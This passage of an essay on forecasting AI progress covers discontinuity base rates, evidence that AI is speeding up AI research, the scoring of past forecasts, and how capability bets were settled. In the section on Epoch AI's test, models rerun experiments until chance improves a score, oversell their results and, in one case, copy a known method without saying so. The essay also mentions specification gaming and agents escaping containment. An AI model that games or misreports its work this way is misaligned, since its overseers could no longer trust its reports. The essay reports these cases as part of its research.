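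The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by looking at 50 technologies that seemed close to a random sample, including aviation, aluminium and roller coasters. He judged whether the history of each contained a plausible discontinuity and how big it was. Between 4 and 12 of the 50 (8 to 24%) had a big one. For technologies that have a big discontinuity at all, Sempere put the chance of one at roughly 1% a year, or about 3% over three years.

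These are one person's quick judgements, and critics disputed several. One pointed out that the cost of computing fell no faster around 1959, when engineers invented the transistor design that Sempere had marked as a possible big jump. Another objected that few people had been trying to improve the quantities measured in cases such as petroleum and car production. AI has had heavy investment for years, so such easy gains should be rarer. The same critic still expected particular AI abilities to appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in language models.

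That concession matters because these forecasts concern particular abilities, while both surveys mostly measured jumps in quantities that people could already track. Famous advances in AI often weren't jumps by this standard. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, won a major contest in 2012. The image recognition trend was based on only two years of earlier results. A new method can also change the speed of progress without a clear jump. For example, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 after the printing press arrived. So the 3% is a reasonable base rate for a break in a broad index of AI progress, but it is too low for the arrival of a new method.

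### One ability for every three orders of magnitude

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the automation company Mechanize, counted new abilities rather than new methods in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They named roughly three groups of abilities that AI had gained in about a decade: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning well enough for mathematics and programming. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period. AI therefore gained about one major ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

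The two versions give the same account of the past but different forecasts if compute stops growing. Besiroglu expected compute to grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before its cost became a sizeable share of world output. Counting by compute, that is enough for about one more major ability. He suggested that AI might still need several, such as staying coherent over long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images and sound as fully as people do. This is part of why Erdil put the full automation of remote work at around 2045.

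If new abilities arrive at a constant rate per order of magnitude of compute, none should appear while compute is fixed. If they arrive at a constant rate per year, the chance of at least one within three years is 63%. If half of the past rate came from time and half from compute, the chance is 39%. Compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year throughout this period, so the record can't show which assumption is right.

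Patel objected that turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1% extra compute, and training it to reason seemed to take only a small fraction, so the next ability might also need little extra compute. Besiroglu replied that the amount looks small only in hindsight. In 2015 nobody had the chips, the trillions of tokens of text or the pre-trained model that a reasoning model builds on.

Both points can be true, and together they suggest that the level of the compute ceiling matters more than whether compute is still growing. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP lets a developer keep everything gained from earlier scaling and add a method that needs little compute, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁰ would rule out most of those earlier gains. However, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that most important software innovations depend on scale and also take compute to discover. If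 so, the supply of new methods will shrink some time after compute stops growing.

### When AI does part of the research

All these rates describe a time when people did nearly all the research. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had changed that at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

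METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

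Forecasts at fixed compute depend on how much faster Anthropic finds better methods, and that figure should be higher than 1.9. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose training compute and better methods each used to contribute half of progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, the contribution from methods has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

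The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, changed its predictions within days. METR's figures imply that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9, added to 1). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs.

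They support the new date with several extrapolations, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the extrapolations rely heavily on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own work. If the index overstates the acceleration, several of the extrapolations will be wrong.

METR's 80% is also disputable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute to test their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If both inputs grow 2.5-fold, so does the rate of progress, but the extra labour alone would raise it only 1.66-fold, which is 44% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. If the company stopped adding chips for experiments,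 the part of the speed-up due to extra compute would fade.

Owen gives the best evidence on whether AI can find a new method by itself. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Fable's technique didn't help.

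Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both oversold the results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly reimplementing SDPO without saying so. The models therefore had trouble carrying out known ideas as well as coming up with new ones.

The two findings are compatible because METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch AI studied AI working alone. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments quickly can greatly speed up a team even if the people supply every original idea. Epoch AI's test is more relevant to estimating a base rate of new methods, but it covers only one task. It was also demanding, because it used a method already known to work, and most ideas in machine learning fail, whether they come from people or AI.

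Newer models may also be getting better at finding new methods. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas.

A faster-rising index also doesn't show that landmark methods are arriving more often. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a single landmark with a large effect. Two landmarks in 16 years imply a 31% chance, which rises to 61% if landmarks now arrive 2.5 times as often but doesn't change if AI has sped up only routine improvements. A multiplier of about 1.5, which gives 43%, seems reasonable because the acceleration is probably real but AI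 has shown little ability to find major methods without people.

### A base rate for the card games

The card-game forecast ends on 31 December 2027, about 13 months after its baseline date. A rate of one landmark at roughly fixed compute in 16 years implies a 6% chance of another within those 13 months, and a rate of two implies 13%. The multiplier of 1.5 raises these to 10% and 18%.

The next landmark might have nothing to do with remembering skills. If one in three landmarks would let a system keep what it learns after losing its notes, the chance falls to between 3% and 6%. That is well below the earlier 15%, but it leaves out the likelier route, in which a developer gradually improves something like Cortex without a landmark. The base rate is a reason to lower the 15% by a few points. It would deserve more weight if Cortex failed to hold on to even three games in a row, because the forecast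 would then depend on a method nobody has found yet.

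## How past capability forecasts have fared

A figure like 15% for the card games is partly a judgement, so it helps to know how accurate past judgements about AI have been. Since 2022 several organisations have collected forecasts of AI capabilities that include probabilities or dates, and enough deadlines have passed to score many of them. Most forecasters expected AI to reach high test scores later than it did. Some of the boldest, including heads of AI companies, expected AI to do things outside tests sooner than it did.

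### A tournament from before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

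| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

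Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters average the score over their questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. Over all four results, the superforecasters average 0.82 and the experts 0.58.

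Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, while a cautious forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

The averages of 0.82 and 0.58 look so bad partly because all four events happened. Someone who answered 99% to every question would have scored almost perfectly on these four and terribly on questions about events that didn't happen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and they didn't underestimate technological progress in general. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01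 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that the trend would continue.

### What researchers and panels expected

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, when 352 of them estimated dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked those dates after ChatGPT appeared and found them "just right" overall. The next survey, a few months before ChatGPT, was less accurate. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay, but it was doing so within months.

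Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median forecast for when machines would beat people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from the previous year. But researchers asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a median of 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, so the 69-year gap suggests that neither date is very reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to take part.

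The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts said about 30% or less, and another quarter said about 81% or more.

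AI solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Such an early date is surprising given a 60% chance by 2040, though not ruled out, because a constant yearly rate over 15 years implies a chance of about 6% in the first year.

Over a few weeks, progress was also faster than LEAP's forecasters expected. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, they predicted what METR's time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%, would be at the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

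### Enthusiasts who were nearly right

The website AI Digest ran a survey at the turn of 2025 that drew 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
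|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

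Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. Epoch AI notes that the revenue figure at the start was already several months old, but revenue then grew almost fivefold, so a forecast of twofold or threefold growth would have been too low even with a newer figure.

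The same people estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time.

Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner. That difference could be chance, but it gives little reason to think enthusiasts make better forecasters. Respondents had also just seen a big jump from OpenAI's o3 model, which most participants in the 2022 tournament could not have imagined. AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with questions that run to the end of the year. It covers benchmarks, revenue and public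 opinion again, as well as how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Eighteen months of misses

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups on the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public were the slowest. Experts did better but were still too slow, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd, who had joined LEAP as a forecaster, included some personal misses:

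| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath at 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) at 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize calibre around 2054 | September 2026 |

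Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were above average for the panel. On the Millennium problems, Todd had given just a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, and the critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd blames two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because nobody knew whether that would last, Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, Todd misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just reached 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks.

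Company leaders' predictions were too early, but by less than their critics suppose. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record. Of five well-known predictions that had come due, it counts one as correct, the olympiad gold medal. The failures include AI writing 90% of code and agents joining the workforce, both predicted for 2025. However, the ledger deliberately selects the most prominent claims and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

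*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project that ends in superintelligence, was also too fast, but not by a wide margin. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July their preliminary figure was 75%. At those speeds, three years of the scenario take four to four and a half years. But even *AI 2027* was too slow on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

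The extrapolations do much worse on work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it managed at Google. For the forecasts in *AI 2027*, the ratios were over 100. A forecaster could therefore have been too pessimistic about test scores but right to doubt that the tests reflect everyday work.

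Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are the most useful comparison for something like the card games, because most of them describe particular tasks rather than scores on a popular benchmark. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores these forecasts as of mid-August. AI had beaten Pokémon and solved the hardest olympiad problem, and had probably made a passable visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done one, producing new mathematics fit for a top journal. It had not planned a wedding or matched strong players at the game *Slay the Spire 2*.

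Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the forecast probabilities look about right. They imply that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would happen by December. By August, roughly three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones had happened.

### Claims that current methods never will

Some sceptics give no date and say that the current approach will never produce a certain ability. This is close to claiming that a baseline system could not have shown the ability however it was trained. Such a claim needs to be written down in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that many people respond by naming a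 new feat that would really convince them.

Even when a sceptic's claim stays fixed, a later success refutes it only if it came from an approach the sceptic had ruled out. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Then o3, a reasoning model, scored about 76%. This refuted the claim that no language model would solve these puzzles, but someone who said in 2023 that bigger versions of GPT-4 would not solve them might still be right.

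In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun gave his best-known example of something language models could not learn from text. If you push a table with an object on it, everyone knows that the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could easily predict that the object would move.

GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in both its pre-training and its fine-tuning on human instructions and feedback, and OpenAI never published enough to separate their effects. We therefore can't tell whether a bigger GPT-3 alone would have failed. But LeCun's reason was wrong whichever change made the difference, because GPT-3.5 was trained only on text. His wider view, that text alone can't give a machine the grasp of the physical world that a robot needs, is harder to test with a one-line question and has not been proved wrong in the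 same way.

Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suspected that the models might be the wrong tool. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) no longer expresses that suspicion. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville attributes the improvement to growing computation. But the agents were built for forecasting, so part of the gain may come from the programs around the models.

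### The bear case, 21 months later

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* made a much fuller argument that none of the known ways to improve AI, including bigger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, would lead to general human-level intelligence. Ruthenis put about 80% on this picture. Success from scaling up any of these methods therefore counts against this forecast, even though someone whose baseline was a pre-trained model would consider it a new method.

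On pre-training, Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and models with 1,000 times the compute to bring only small refinements. GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4.5, but it probably used less training compute, so its success is almost no evidence of what a giant pre-training run would have done, and the forecast still hasn't been properly tested.

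Ruthenis's bear case for AI did poorly on mathematics. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, calling it "not that difficult", but guessed that longer reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics in general. FrontierMath was still unbeaten at the end of 2025, when the best score was about 41%. Within another ten months, AI had solved a Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems. Todd attributes AI progress over this period to pre-training, reinforcement learning, inference compute and better agents, all of which were in use when Ruthenis wrote. If Todd is right, scaling up known methods was enough to produce these results.

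*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that companies were also buying expert-written training data for the skills that benchmarks measure. The progress therefore doesn't show that bigger runs alone were enough. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the mathematical progress came from this data, from larger runs or from unpublished training techniques. Ruthenis had acknowledged that if AI did solve mathematics, the rest of the forecast might be worthless.

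Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading, because people would be choosing the problem and picking out the good answer. This prediction failed in mathematics, where by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, so the results don't depend on a generous interpretation. It still looks reasonable for AI research, since both models that Epoch AI tested on inventing a training method fell well short.

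Another prediction, that reinforcement learning would not carry over to areas where a program can't easily check the answer, has partly held up. Cotra calls AI agents' writing poor, and several people told Cotra that agents can prove a new theorem but can't explain it well enough to publish. Nor has an AI planned a wedding from start to finish. Results from Pokémon count against the prediction. Discussion under the essay raised a model beating the game at the first attempt as something that would change Ruthenis's mind. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and a month later Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. It is not public whether larger runs or new training methods produced these results.

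Ruthenis thought that models were no better at staying on course through a long task than GPT-3.5 was. That claim was too strong even for 2025, and METR's time horizon has grown a great deal since. But Ruthenis also argued that METR's tasks were unrealistically tidy, and Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google support that.

The last part of the bear case can't be scored yet. Ruthenis expected language models to remain useful tools into the 2030s, until someone found a different approach, probably within 5 to 15 years. The surprising revenue doesn't contradict this, since useful tools can earn a lot of money.

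### Using the record at a fixed training budget

Almost all these questions were about when AI would reach a score, by any means. A forecaster who expected slower progress on FrontierMath may have underestimated the growth in compute, the improvement in methods or the money spent on data, and the outcome doesn't show which. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for past pessimism by moving a forecast a few years earlier when compute is capped.

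Some people answered the AI Digest survey before OpenAI announced the jump in o3's results and some after, so the survey shows how forecasts respond to a new method. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median was about 30% below the final result, while the later group's was about 10% above it. Forecasters who wait for a new method's first results will do better, but the capability may already have arrived by then.

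A few people have predicted methods. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, described models that would write notes to themselves and then become agents, well before chain of thought was common. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits him with this and with a good estimate of the largest training run of 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo's essay also made several wrong predictions about politics and culture, such as an internet split into rival ideological camps. The forecast is impressive, but it is only one example, and people remember it partly because it came true.

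Selection affects the larger surveys too. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, and a benchmark usually gets into a survey because models are already making some progress on it. A capability that no system has shown has neither advantage. The tournament's 38 answered questions were also only those with early deadlines.

The outcomes also provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because they were correlated. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 that all four would happen, or about one in 32,000. But all four depended on the same advances in language models. If an olympiad medal practically guaranteed the other three, the implied chance was 2.3%, or one in 43. That is still a bad miss, but the four results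 together are closer to one bad miss than to four separate ones.

Forecasters have generally underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to go a little above 15% for the card games. The compute ceiling and the lack of any existing score are reasons not to go much higher. The nearest precedent is Cotra's harder tasks, which were each given a 20% chance. About one in five has been achieved so far. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no reason to think a forecast near 15% is badly wrong.

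## How bets on AI capabilities are worded and settled

Scoring a 15% forecast for the card games requires deciding whether a model passed. People who bet on AI have to agree on rules for deciding this before they know the result, so their bets are a good test of which rules work.

The odds of a bet also show what each side has to believe for the bet to be worth taking:

break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + opponent's stake)

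In August 2026 five people bet on whether AI will bring explosive economic growth to the United States by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), those who expect it staked $60,000 in total against $240,000, so they break even on average if the chance is 60/300, or 20%. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $10,000 against $40,000. A bettor with his stake who put the chance at 30% would expect to gain 0.3 × 40,000 − 0.7 × 10,000 = $5,000. Anyone who put it below 20% would expect to gain by taking the other side. The odds therefore set only a limit on each side's belief, since someone betting on explosive growth might put the chance at 21% or 90%.

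### Seven milestones and a training run

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
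- A developer uses more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices, to train a single model.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed.
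- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3:1 in their own favour for 2030. One person took the first bet at $500 each. Another took the second, staking $1,500 against their $500, and so needed a probability of winning above 75% to expect a profit. A critic pointed out that someone could believe everything in the original post, including its 30% figure, and still sensibly decline to bet. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even on average, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

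The version at even odds was also easier to lose than it looked. If each of the seven events had an independent 20% chance, at least two would happen 42% of the time. At 25% each, that rises to 56%. The events weren't independent, since most depended on general progress in AI, but a long list with a low threshold still favours the side that expects change.

Barnett's confidence fell within months, after a large jump in scores on MATH. He downloaded the problems and found that many were simple calculations. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the people who set it had not fine-tuned anything larger. One of his opponents replied that much of the ability must have been latent in models that existed when they made the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, although he didn't think he had lost yet, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Looking back, Barnett found fault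 with nearly every milestone. In APPS, for example, a wrong program could pass all the tests. He still thought they had been right about the dishwashing robot.

The training-run milestone is the most relevant one for forecasts at fixed compute, because a gigantic training run counted as evidence of fast progress, just as high scores did. A person betting on fast progress could win the same payout with two high scores from a model trained with little compute, which would suggest better methods, or with one high score and one gigantic training run, which would suggest more spending. To test methods, the bet would have needed to exclude high scores from models that took more than a certain amount of compute.

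The two halves of the compute threshold, 10³⁰ FLOP and $1 billion, were far apart. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of top speed, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 1,400 times less than 10³⁰, so in practice the dollar figure was the threshold. To calculate it, Barnett and Besiroglu named a published method for estimating FLOP and used the lowest price among Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They adjusted older runs for falling prices, by 30% a year or by a credible estimate, whichever helped their opponent.

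### What counts as a gold medal

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, expected slower and smoother AI progress than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In November 2021, they found a bet that would separate their views, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Contestants there solve six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours a day. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

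They didn't bet money. Christiano proposed to pay in "epistemic credit", which measures how much more an observer should trust the person who gave the outcome a higher probability:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits.

One bit means an observer who used to trust the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. The 0.13 bits would have given Christiano about 1.1 times the weight. Christiano later played this down, because neither had studied the question for more than a few hours.

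Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, which was difficult to define. His rule was to use problem 6, but to switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule could still pick a problem that is hard for people but easy for software. One commenter pointed out that if problem 6 of the 2005 contest had been geometry, the rule would have picked problem 3, an inequality that the right program might prove in one line. The gold medal criterion had a similar weakness. Christiano thought a traditional theorem prover with little general ability could win gold in the 10 to 20% of years with convenient problems.

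The two had also never agreed on the exact event. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. The difference mattered to traders on Manifold, a prediction market site where people bet play money and the price serves as a probability, because the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged a success. Before the 2025 contest, traders argued there about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. One said it could, if the developer confirmed that the model had never seen them. Another said it couldn't, because the model didn't exist when the 2024 contest took place. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now counted.

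He then published much more detailed rules, which Manifold also hosts:

- The software and the computer cluster must exist before the contest, and the developer must have chosen the settings. Nobody may adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- The system gets 4.5 hours for each day's problems. A company may not make a hundred attempts and report the best, though one system may divide its computing power among a hundred approaches.
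- People may translate the problems into a formal language, but the translation may not make them easier. If a problem asks for an answer and a proof, the AI has to find both.
- If the developer doesn't reveal the running time, Christiano will ask. If he gets no answer and the design seems to benefit from a very large computing budget, he will assume that the system ran over time.
- If the attempt comes within a week of the contest, he will presume that the developer didn't tamper with the system. After a longer delay he will grow more suspicious.
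- If it is unclear how judges would grade the proofs, he will settle at his own probability that they deserve a gold.

Of most of these complications he wrote that he doubted they would come up. The exception was the undisclosed running time.

In July 2025 both Google and OpenAI achieved gold-level results. Christiano confirmed the outcome and the market resolved yes that December.

The result revealed little about its cause. Christiano had written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden AI takeoff from 30% to about 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. But the terms limited time, not training compute or the number of chips, so a gold from a much larger training run would also have counted. After the result, one commenter under Christiano's post admitted to having lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

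### Five pictures and the wrong victory

The third bet was about image generation. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user asked for it on the fox. Scott Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this within months. A reader called Vitor thought a real solution would require something close to full human intelligence.

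They agreed on five prompts, such as "pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball". On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. The stake was $100, and Gwern, a writer on AI, would judge if they disagreed.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory and reported that Google's Imagen had passed on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He asked readers to be lenient about whether a robot with a little hat counted as a farmer.

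Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its workers rate each picture. Only the cat prompt clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. The test also showed that the cat prompt, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", was ambiguous about who is wearing the hat. Alexander withdrew the claim.

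Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, then became the judge for a question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, about whether any model would win the bet during 2023. The forecast on *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%. In January 2024 Chen awarded DALL-E 3 two of the five prompts, one fewer than it needed, and the question resolved no. Forecasters had to predict the judge's strictness as well as the technology, and the strictness may have been harder to predict.

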